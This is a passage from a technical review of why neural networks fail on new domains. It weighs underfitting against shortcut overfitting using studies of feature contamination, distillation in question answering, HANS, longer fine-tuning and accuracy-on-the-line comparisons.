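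With a tenth of that strength, target error stayed above 0.7 throughout training, but its make-up changed. At first nearly all of it was underfitting, because the network had not yet learned the source domain. As source error fell, misalignment, non-invariance and inseparability replaced the underfitting. The target error alone would have shown little of this change. Fixing the underfitting did not improve transfer in this run.

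On the coloured digits, the dependence penalty made the representation similar across source and target domains, and transfer improved. On Camelyon17, similarity between domains in the representation did not correlate with target error. Galstyan and colleagues also found that which part of the error was largest depended on the method, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. A diagnosis made on one dataset, or at one point in training, may therefore not apply to another.

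### Learning features that do not predict the label

Gradient starvation and last-layer retraining both concern competition between a core feature and a shortcut. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks can fail without any shortcut. They first asked whether a network would transfer well if it were trained to copy a good representation.

The researchers used six large pretrained models known to perform well on new domains, such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. For each of these teachers, they trained a student with the same architecture from random weights. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of the source images by minimizing the distance between the two networks' outputs. The researchers then fitted a linear head to the teacher's representation and another to the student's, using only source labels,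 and tested each on source and target data. They repeated this on eight datasets.

The students did about as well as their teachers on the source but much worse on the target, though still better than standard networks trained on the source. On the ImageNet-based datasets, they closed about half of the average gap between standard networks and teachers, after adjusting for differences in source accuracy. They closed less of it on DomainNet and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps.

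Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain the remaining gap, because the student copies any shortcuts in the teacher's representation and these should hurt both models equally. But the student is trained only on source images, so it can also learn a shortcut to the teacher's representation. If cows usually stand on grass in the source, the student can reproduce the part of the teacher's output that represents cows by relying partly on the grass. It would then match the teacher on source images and fail on a cow at the beach. The experiment shows that a good training objective is not enough, but it does not rule out shortcuts.

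The student's random initialization may help explain why these results differ from the more hopeful ones. The networks whose features transferred well in the Waterbirds, CelebA and domain generalization experiments had all been pretrained, while the students and the Camelyon17 network with an error of 0.287 had not. Part of what a new head recovers may therefore come from pretraining rather than from the source domains. Pretraining cannot explain all of it, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the pretrained features alone were insufficient, and because the networks trained on two-part images learned most of the core features from scratch, although those images were simple.

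Zhang and colleagues' theory describes a mechanism that needs no shortcut. They consider inputs of the form

$$x=\sum_{j\in \text{core}} y\,z_j m_j+\sum_{j\in \text{background}} z_j m_j,$$

where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), each $m_j$ is a separate direction in the input and each $z_j$ is a random size. The core features point one way for positive examples and the other way for negative ones. The background features have the same distribution for both labels, so they say nothing about the label. In the source, every $z_j$ is between 0 and 1. In the target, the background sizes are between −1 and 0, and the core features are unchanged.

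A classifier that used only the core features would be perfect in both domains. The researchers proved that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent from random weights does well on the source but fails on the target, because it also learns the background features. They call this *feature contamination*, and it happens even with weight decay.

The cause is the standard activation function, ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's input is negative. Once a neuron begins to respond to positive examples, they increase its weights on everything they contain, including the background. The neuron is mostly inactive on negative examples, so they have little effect on its weights, and the background weights grow. In a linear model, negative examples would push the background weights back down by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks do not have this problem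 in the same setting.

Suppose the neuron gives a weight of 1 to each of two features, one core and one background. On a positive source example, both features are 0.5, so the neuron's input is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and it is active. On a positive target example, the core feature is still 0.5 but the background feature is −0.5, so the input is 0 and the neuron is inactive and no longer passes on the core feature.

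Neither underfitting nor overfitting the source domain explains this failure. The network has learned the core feature, and the background features do not predict the label in the source, so relying on them is not overfitting as defined here. The experiment with tinted photographs of cats and dogs may be similar, since the tint was unrelated to the label, although Nagarajan and colleagues proposed a different cause.

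The theory shows that contamination is possible, but it is less clear how common it is outside this model. In the model, every background feature reverses direction in the target domain, which is a severe change. The backgrounds of photographs usually change less systematically.

Contamination would also be hard to recognize with the tests described above. A new head cannot use a neuron that no longer activates, so the four-part decomposition would count the lost information as inseparability, just as it would if the network had never learned the core feature. Low accuracy after refitting the head therefore does not establish underfitting, even when the head is refitted on labelled target data.

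## Making small models fit their source domains better

Changing how a model is trained tests the underfitting account more directly than refitting its classifier head, which shows what the trained network already contains. The test is to improve a fixed-size model's performance on its source domains, without giving it any information about the target, and see whether target accuracy also rises. Small models suit this test because they are more likely to underfit. Researchers have tried it with knowledge distillation, longer training and more pretraining.

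### Distillation in question answering

Sultan and colleagues argue for the underfitting account using extractive reading comprehension, in which a model receives a question and a passage containing the answer and must mark where the answer starts and ends. Their benchmark has six source datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SearchQA), each with roughly 60,000 to 120,000 training questions. The six target datasets include questions about biomedicine (BioASQ), film plots (DuoRC) and school textbooks (TextbookQA). Answers are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares some words with the correct one.

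The small model was BERT-base, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters. For each training method, the researchers trained six models, leaving out a different source dataset each time, and averaged their scores on the targets. They chose all settings using held-out source data.

The teacher was BERT-large, with 345 million parameters, trained by ERM on the same source datasets. For every position in the passage, a network computes one score for the answer starting there and another for it ending there. The student minimizes

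$$\left\|z_s(x)-\frac{z_t(x)}{T}\right\|^2,$$

where $z_s(x)$ and $z_t(x)$ are the student's and teacher's scores and $T$ is a constant that makes the teacher's scores less extreme. An ordinary label marks one position as right and all others as equally wrong, whereas the teacher's scores also indicate which wrong positions came close. The loss contains no labels, so the student learns about the correct answers only through the teacher.

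A second version added synthetic questions. A BART-large question generator, trained on each source dataset, produced 500,000 questions per dataset about Wikipedia passages. The student learned the teacher's scores on these questions first, then on the original ones.

They compared distillation with three forms of domain-invariant learning. *Domain-adversarial training* adds a classifier that predicts the source dataset from the representation, and trains the representation to make that prediction fail. *Episodic training* updates part of the network while the rest comes from a weaker model trained on a different source dataset, so that each part learns to work with one it wasn't trained alongside. *Meta-learning* splits the source datasets into two groups at each step and favors updates on one group that also improve performance on the other.

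| Training method | Source F1 | Target F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.0 | 53.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | not reported | 53.5 |
| Episodic training | not reported | 53.7 |
| Meta-learning | not reported | 53.6 |
| Distillation | 76.4 | 56.2 |
| Distillation with synthetic questions | 77.2 | 57.6 |

Distillation improved the score on every target dataset. With synthetic questions, the gain over ERM ranged from 1.5 points on RelEx, where ERM already scored 83.3, to 7.4 points on DROP, where ERM scored 37.8. Domain-invariant learning improved scores by at most 0.6 points on average. The paper reports these gains as statistically significant, but they are smaller than the typical spread of about one point among the six models.

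Adding each of the three methods to distillation lowered target F1 from 56.2 to 55.4 with domain-adversarial training, 55.5 with episodic training and 55.8 with meta-learning. This is close to the result described at the start as most informative, in which better source learning raises target accuracy and adding an invariance penalty removes part of that gain.

The combined results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the settings by source F1. This favors penalties that preserve source accuracy, even if another would give better target accuracy. For domain-adversarial training with distillation, it selected the weakest of the three penalties tried, and for meta-learning the researchers tried only one. The paper does not report the source scores of the domain-invariant models, which would show whether the penalties had caused underfitting.

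Sultan and colleagues also asked whether distillation had taught the student what the invariance methods teach. They took the questions on which an invariance method beat ERM and measured how much of that method's score the other models achieved. The distilled students came closest to that score for all three methods. But a student that is better overall would do well on almost any set of questions, so this does not establish that it had learned the same patterns.

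### How much the gains show

The paper claims that target performance improves faster than source performance. Distillation with synthetic questions raised source F1 by 2.9% and target F1 by 8.5% relative to ERM. The percentages differ partly because the target score started lower. Measured as a share of the remaining error, the gains are nearly equal: 2.2 of a possible 25.0 points on the source (8.8%) and 4.5 of a possible 46.9 on the target (9.6%). The improvement clearly carried over to new domains, but whether it was larger there depends on how it is measured.

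The target gain was about twice the source gain in points. In the earlier worked example, a model that learns to read the core feature on more inputs, instead of guessing, gains equally in both domains. The larger target gain could mean only that the targets had more room for improvement. It could also mean that the student replaced some shortcuts with core features, which helps the target much more than the source.

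One of the paper's examples suggests that the distilled student replaced some shortcuts. A question asks which fictional universe the character Polar Boy is from, and the passage describes him as "from the 30th century of the DC Universe". The ERM model answered "30th century", apparently because those words follow "from", while the student answered "DC Universe". Sultan and colleagues say the student learned to ignore a spurious match between question and passage. If so, a better fit to the source domain reduced overfitting to it in this case, and the gain in F1 alone does not favour either underfitting or overfitting as the explanation.

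The evidence that ERM underfitted is also indirect. The paper does not report training error, so classical overfitting could also explain the low source F1. Every model trained for at most two epochs (passes through the data), and the researchers kept the epoch that scored better on held-out source data. For ERM, that was the second epoch in all six runs. Held-out performance had therefore not begun to fall, which suggests that training was too short.

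But if training was too short, ERM might have caught up by training for longer. The student that received synthetic questions trained for an additional epoch on them. If it used all of them, it saw roughly three times as many training examples as the ERM model. Extra training cannot explain plain distillation's 3.1-point gain on the targets, because plain distillation used the same questions as ERM for the same two epochs.

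### Separating the effects of distillation

Distillation changes several things at once. The teacher is larger than BERT-base and may have learned more from pretraining. The synthetic questions add new Wikipedia text, along with whatever the question generator learned in training. The teacher's graded scores might help even if the teacher had learned no more than the student.

Theory suggests that graded scores alone can help by reducing overfitting. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarizes earlier results. One is that training on ideal probabilities instead of single labels reduces the variance of the training loss, because a single label depends partly on chance. If annotators would choose one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the label records only one of them. Another result is that repeated rounds of *self-distillation*, in which the teacher and student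 are the same kind of model, act as increasingly strong regularization.

Ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, shows how. It splits the training labels into independent components and keeps a fraction $d/(d+c)$ of each, where $d$ is the component's strength in the inputs and $c$ is the size of the penalty. A student trained in the same way on the first model's predictions keeps that fraction again, so the total is

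$$\left(\frac{d}{d+c}\right)^2.$$

If the teacher kept 90% of a strong component, the student keeps 81%, and if the teacher kept 50% of a weak one, the student keeps 25%. The student therefore fits the original training labels less closely than the teacher did, but its error on new source data may still fall if the weak components were mostly noise. A rise in held-out source F1 after distillation is thus consistent with the earlier model having overfit its training data.

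To separate these causes in question answering, one could train BERT-base in five ways:

| What the student learns from | Graded scores | Larger teacher | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels, with as many updates as the longest run below | no | no | no |
| A BERT-base teacher | yes | no | no |
| A BERT-large teacher | yes | yes | no |
| A BERT-base teacher, with synthetic questions | yes | no | yes |
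| A BERT-large teacher, with synthetic questions | yes | yes | yes |

Sultan and colleagues ran the third and fifth. If a BERT-base teacher gave most of the gain, the larger teacher's knowledge would not be the main cause. Recording training error would show whether each student fitted its training data more or less closely than ERM did. Comparing students with equal source F1 would also help, because if source fit determines transfer, they should have similar target F1 however they were trained.

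Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, made the same-size comparison for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in general text. They trained models with 0.7 to 8.0 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared each distilled model with a baseline trained without a teacher on the same data in the same order. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The source measure used held-out FineWeb-Edu pages, and the target measure used 11 other collections, including news, legal documents, mathematics and code.

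The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity over that baseline. All teachers and students trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Student size | Teacher size | Source improvement | Target improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.7 billion | −0.3% | 1.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 8.0 billion | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 8.0 billion | 0.7 billion | −3.2% | 1.4% |
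| 8.0 billion | 3.8 billion | −0.6% | 4.8% |
| 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion | 0.8% | 7.1% |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, a teacher of the same size gave about half the target improvement of the largest teacher, but only about a quarter of the source improvement. So a teacher need not be larger than the student to help, and it helps mainly on the target. Teachers smaller than the student made the source fit worse but still improved the target, so a better source fit cannot explain that improvement. This looks more like what happened when stronger regularization improved linear classifiers on unseen domains.

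The control is imperfect because teacher and student were trained on different samples from the same collection, so even a teacher of the same size had seen some text that the student had not. Lu and Liu also used the evaluation results, which include the target collections, to choose the weight on the teacher's outputs. And perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a student that merely became less confident could improve on unfamiliar text without learning anything transferable. This may have happened to the largest student with the smallest teacher. Its target perplexity improved by 1.4%, but its average accuracy on 15 question-answering and reasoning tests fell by 0.3%.

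The models trained without a teacher give a simpler picture of how source fit relates to transfer:

| Training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters: source, target perplexity | 8.0 billion parameters: source, target perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.2, 39.8 | 12.8, 18.5 |
| 50 billion | 14.9, 20.6 | 9.1, 11.7 |
| 100 billion | 13.7, 17.8 | 8.1, 10.6 |
| 300 billion | 12.5, 16.1 | 6.8, 10.1 |

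More training and larger models lowered both source and target perplexity throughout, as the underfitting account predicts. But between 100 and 300 billion training tokens, the large model's source perplexity fell by about 16% and its target perplexity by only 5%, while the small model's fell by about 9% and 10%. Models with similar source perplexity also differed on the target. The small model after 300 billion tokens and the large one after 10 billion had source perplexities of 12.5 and 12.8, but target perplexities of 16.1 and 18.5. The small model had seen 30 times as much text, and the variety of that text may have mattered more than source fit.

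These results come from pretraining, where the source is already broad and no text repeats within a run, whereas a question-answering model is trained more than once on a narrower source. The experiment supports the idea that distillation can help in ways other than improving the fit to the source, but it does not show how much of the 3.1-point gain in question answering came from them.

### HANS, a test for shortcuts in language

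The two-epoch limit also raises the question of what a small language model learns if fine-tuning continues. The clearest early evidence comes from MultiNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, in which a model judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise).

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI use three related shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". A narrower shortcut is to assume that the premise implies any unbroken run of its words, and the narrowest is to assume that it implies any complete grammatical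 unit within it. A model using the narrowest shortcut would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

The training data support all three shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could label those correctly by learning another shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, while still relying on word overlap elsewhere.

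Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, 10,000 for each shortcut. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that always uses the shortcuts scores 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT-base. All four were almost always right where the shortcut works, but mostly scored below 10% where it fails. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. People recruited online scored 76% overall and did equally well on both halves, so sentence difficulty does not explain the models' pattern of errors.

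McCoy and colleagues doubted that BERT lacked the necessary grammar, because it does well on tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. This looks like source-domain overfitting in a model with enough capacity to do better. But the added examples came from the same templates as the test, so the target was no longer unseen. When the researchers withheld some templates from training, BERT's performance on them was uneven. It scored 0% on passive sentences that imply the hypothesis, probably because it had seen only passives that don't and had learned a new shortcut from them.

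### Longer fine-tuning and rare exceptions

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that part of BERT's failure on HANS came from ending fine-tuning too early. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four, and selected a checkpoint by held-out MultiNLI accuracy. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

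| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base, earlier result | 84.0% | 53.8% |
| BERT-base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large, longer fine-tuning | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base, longer fine-tuning | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, longer fine-tuning | 89.1% | 77.1% |

BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three epochs but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. Its HANS score was still only 62.5%. If it remained nearly perfect on the half of HANS where the shortcut works, it was right on only about a quarter of the other half.

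The delay comes from the exceptions. Tu and colleagues found 727 training examples, out of 393,000, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it, a higher count than that of McCoy and colleagues. A model that went from getting all such cases wrong to getting them all right would gain less than 0.2 points of overall accuracy. The training loss on a wider group of exceptions, those with at least 80% overlap, took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Held-out accuracy on that group levelled off around epoch 10, and overall accuracy around epoch 5.

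To check that the exceptions were responsible, the researchers removed training examples whose premise does not imply the hypothesis, starting with those with the most word overlap. Removing 6.4% of the training data this way brought most pretrained models down to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples made no difference. Pretraining had helped the models learn more from a few exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions.

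These results match neither account's prediction for longer training, because target accuracy kept rising after source accuracy had levelled off. The model relied on a shortcut because it had underfitted the rare source examples that contradict the shortcut, much as the image network did on Waterbirds. Fitting the source more closely corrected this, but the improvement barely showed in overall source accuracy. Tu and colleagues conclude that stopping when held-out source accuracy levels off is a poor rule for models that will be used on new domains.

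Longer fine-tuning does not overcome every shortcut. The researchers repeated the test with Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to recognize questions that mean the same thing. Questions with identical words nearly always have the same meaning, and only 247 of the 364,000 training examples are exceptions. The target, PAWS, includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with the two adjectives swapped. BERT-base scored 36.1% after longer fine-tuning, compared with 33.5% in earlier work and 40.6% for a version with no pretraining. There may have been too few exceptions for the model to learn this harder pattern. Models trained directly on the target data soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples.

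Training on related datasets at the same time helped where exceptions were scarce. It raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS, though RoBERTa-base did not improve on HANS. The gain again depended on exceptions in the main training set. Removing 228 of them lowered the PAWS score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) proposes the more direct method of fine-tuning for three ordinary epochs and then for three more on the hard minority examples alone.

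The findings on HANS make the question-answering experiment harder to interpret for two reasons. First, training BERT-base by ERM for more than two epochs might have improved its target performance, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of distillation. Second, BERT-large relied on the word-overlap shortcut less than BERT-base did after the same fine-tuning, so a BERT-large teacher might make its student less reliant on shortcuts as well as improve its source fit. It would not necessarily do so, since students that copied a robust teacher's image representation still did much worse than the teacher on new domains.

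### How much pretraining it takes to prefer the core feature

A model may also use a shortcut when the training data contain no exceptions to it. Whether it does then depends on the biases it had before fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how pretraining changes those biases. It compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

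They built 20 classification tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and no negative sentence has either property. Either feature alone therefore predicts the training labels perfectly. In the test sentences the two features conflict, and a model's score ranges from −1 if it always follows the surface feature to 1 if it always follows the linguistic one. The test sentences also came from different templates than the training sentences, so that a model could not succeed by memorizing sentence patterns.

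Separate control tasks had only one feature to learn. Most models solved these almost perfectly, even with little pretraining. But models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words could not learn two grammatical features well, and the main results exclude those cases.

When both features were available, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer generally followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base often preferred the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The models needed much less pretraining to represent a feature than they did before they tended to rely on it.

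The researchers then replaced a small share of the training data with sentences that contradict the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when the share was between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 contradicting examples out of 10,000. Models with more pretraining therefore need fewer exceptions to switch. Tu and colleagues similarly found that pretrained models learn from a few hundred exceptions.

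The surface feature also mattered. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without contradicting examples, but they relied much more on capitalization than on grammar. The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining. The researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller training sets, and RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on other kinds of text.

In these tasks, a model that follows the surface feature has overfitted the source in the sense used here. It already fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, so fitting that data better cannot help, but more pretraining can. The model can be called undertrained only if "training" includes pretraining, which the usual statements of the underfitting account leave unspecified.

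### Recent results with small students

Newer small models still have this problem. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled a DeBERTa-v3 model with 71 million parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 494 million from larger models of the same families. After ordinary distillation, the students scored about 82% on MultiNLI but only 52.3% and 51.7% on HANS. They still relied largely on the word-overlap shortcut despite their good source scores. The main results include no student trained without a teacher, so they do not show whether distillation increased or reduced this reliance.

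The researchers also distilled on paraphrases. A language model rewrote each training example in several ways, keeping its meaning and label but changing surface properties such as sentence structure, vocabulary and length. Their full method gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's predictions stay the same across paraphrases. The table shows the DeBERTa student's accuracy on inference and F1 on question answering.

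| Dataset | Role | Distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | source | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| HANS | target | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| SNLI | target | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| SQuAD-v2 | source | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| NewsQA | target | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Natural Questions | target | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the paraphrases, and the weights added little for this student. On the inference task, source and target accuracy rose together. On question answering, source F1 fell by 19 points while F1 on the two target datasets rose by 15 and 24 points. The Qwen student also did worse on the source and better on the targets, losing 28 points on SQuAD-v2 and gaining 3 on NewsQA and 16 on Natural Questions.

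The overfitting account predicts a large loss on the source and a large gain on the target when training removes a shortcut. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases shifted the training data away from the original source. The student may also have simply declined to answer less often. SQuAD-v2 includes many questions that the passage does not answer, and the correct response to those is to decline. A student that declined less often would lose points on those questions and gain points on any target where most questions have answers. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happened.

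The same study varied the amount of training data for the full method on the inference task. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 MultiNLI examples raised the DeBERTa student from 83.3% to 87.4% on the source and from 52.0% to 68.2% on HANS. The Qwen student improved from 81.9% to 85.6% on the source and from 53.2% to 66.2% on HANS. If the samples were random, the smaller one would contain about 9 of the 727 exceptions counted by Tu and colleagues, and the larger one about 93. The students trained on more data would then have had more exceptions to learn from as well as a closer fit, so these figures support the underfitting account but don't show that fit alone was responsible.

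Distillation seems to help less as the student grows. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares language models of several sizes on reasoning and instruction-following tasks and reports an improvement of only about 1.3% for models with 7 billion parameters. This would be expected if small models have the most left to learn, but the figure does not separate source-domain from target-domain performance.

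Distillation can also improve a small model's source fit while damaging its transfer. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) started from an 86-million-parameter CLIP image model that could already classify ImageNet photographs without training on them. The researchers then distilled a larger CLIP model into it, using ImageNet images, 1% of which were labeled.

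| Test set | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 46.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 47.0% | 41.1% |

Accuracy rose by 12 points on the source and by 9 on the most similar target, but fell on two of the other targets. The paper attributes the losses to overfitting the training distribution. Unlike BERT-base, which could not answer reading-comprehension questions before fine-tuning, this student could already do the task on all the targets, so training on the source could lower its accuracy there. A closer fit to the source is more likely to help a small model that has not yet learned the task than one that already learned a transferable version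 of it in pretraining.

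## Comparisons across many trained models

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training and observed the effect on a few kinds of model. Researchers have also plotted source accuracy against target accuracy for hundreds or thousands of models that differ in architecture, size, training time and data. If most models underfit the source, target accuracy should rise with source accuracy. If shortcuts dominate, target accuracy should start to fall when source accuracy is high, as in the earlier worked example.

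### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks and transformers. For each source dataset, they trained many models and tested them on held-out source data and on one or more targets.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the relationship between two accuracies tends to bend near the top of the scale. Miller and colleagues straighten it with the *probit*, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 98%. Models lie on a line if

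$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=\text{slope}\times\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+\text{offset}.$$

With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.47, for example, source accuracies of 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% correspond to target accuracies of about 32%, 64%, 88% and 97%. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 2 as source accuracy rises.

The table shows how well a line fitted some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of variation in target accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

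| Source | Target | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
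| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 | 63 |

These results favour the underfitting account. Changing a model's size, regularization or training time moved it along the same line, as did training on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the full set. If shortcuts had been the main problem, some changes that raised source accuracy should have lowered target accuracy. Where such a line holds, the model with the best source accuracy is also the best choice for the target.

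However, several of these targets were close to their sources. ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2 came from attempts to repeat the original collection process, so shortcuts learned from the source would mostly still work on them. The line also does not explain why target accuracy is lower than source accuracy.

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, was an exception. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) only reduced it. High source accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something that transfers. This fits the earlier finding that the make-up of the target error there varied between networks and hospitals.

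### When a line should form

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. Suppose each class is a cloud of points with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, centred at $\mu$ for positive examples and $-\mu$ for negative ones. In the target, the centre moves to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the accuracies satisfy

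$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The last term measures how closely the shift lines up with the direction the classifier uses. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so this term is close to zero. With 100,000 dimensions, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=\sigma=1$, its absolute value is below 0.005 at least 95% of the time. All classifiers then lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

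A shortcut that reverses in the target violates the theory's main assumption, because the shift then points against a feature that the classifiers learned from the source. The last term is most negative for the classifiers that rely most on that feature. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an adversary who knows the models and chooses the shift to hurt them. A line is therefore evidence that the shift did not specifically affect features on which the models differed, but the models may still have used shortcuts.

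The theory also explains one of the exceptions. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the target was CIFAR-10 with random noise equally strong in every direction, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

### Effective robustness

A method can raise target accuracy simply by raising source accuracy, so researchers need a way to tell whether it has done anything more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define *effective robustness* as the distance above the line,

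$$\rho(f)=\text{target accuracy of } f-\beta(\text{source accuracy of } f),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the target accuracy that ordinary models with source accuracy $x$ would have. The researchers fitted this baseline to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, using a scale similar to the probit. In all, they tested 204 models under 213 conditions, which included both natural changes in the images and artificial ones.

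Most techniques intended to make models robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which gave small gains. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. More data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

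A change that lowers a model's accuracy on both the source and the target can still give it positive effective robustness. Suppose a ten-class model with 95% source accuracy and 88% target accuracy lies on the line in the earlier numerical example. If it guesses at random half the time, its accuracy drops to 52.5% on the source and 49% on the target. The line predicts a target accuracy of about 34% at that source accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is now 15 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in target accuracy that an intervention produces. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

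Controlling for source accuracy also helps to interpret the effect of model size. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on images that are altered by gradually increasing amounts, reports that larger models did better on the altered images. But in one family of transformers, the correlation between size and target accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for source accuracy. So larger models did better on the target because they did better on the source, as the underfitting account predicts. Among models with equal source accuracy, larger ones tended to do slightly worse, which is weak evidence for the overfitting account.

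The same control matters when researchers compare targets with each other. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of source performance before correlating language models' performance on two targets. Without this step, the correlation would mostly reflect that some models are better overall.

### DomainBed

To test whether specialized methods improve on ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and target domain, and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art performance across the datasets.

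Their ERM results also exceeded the best published results on four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | ERM on DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
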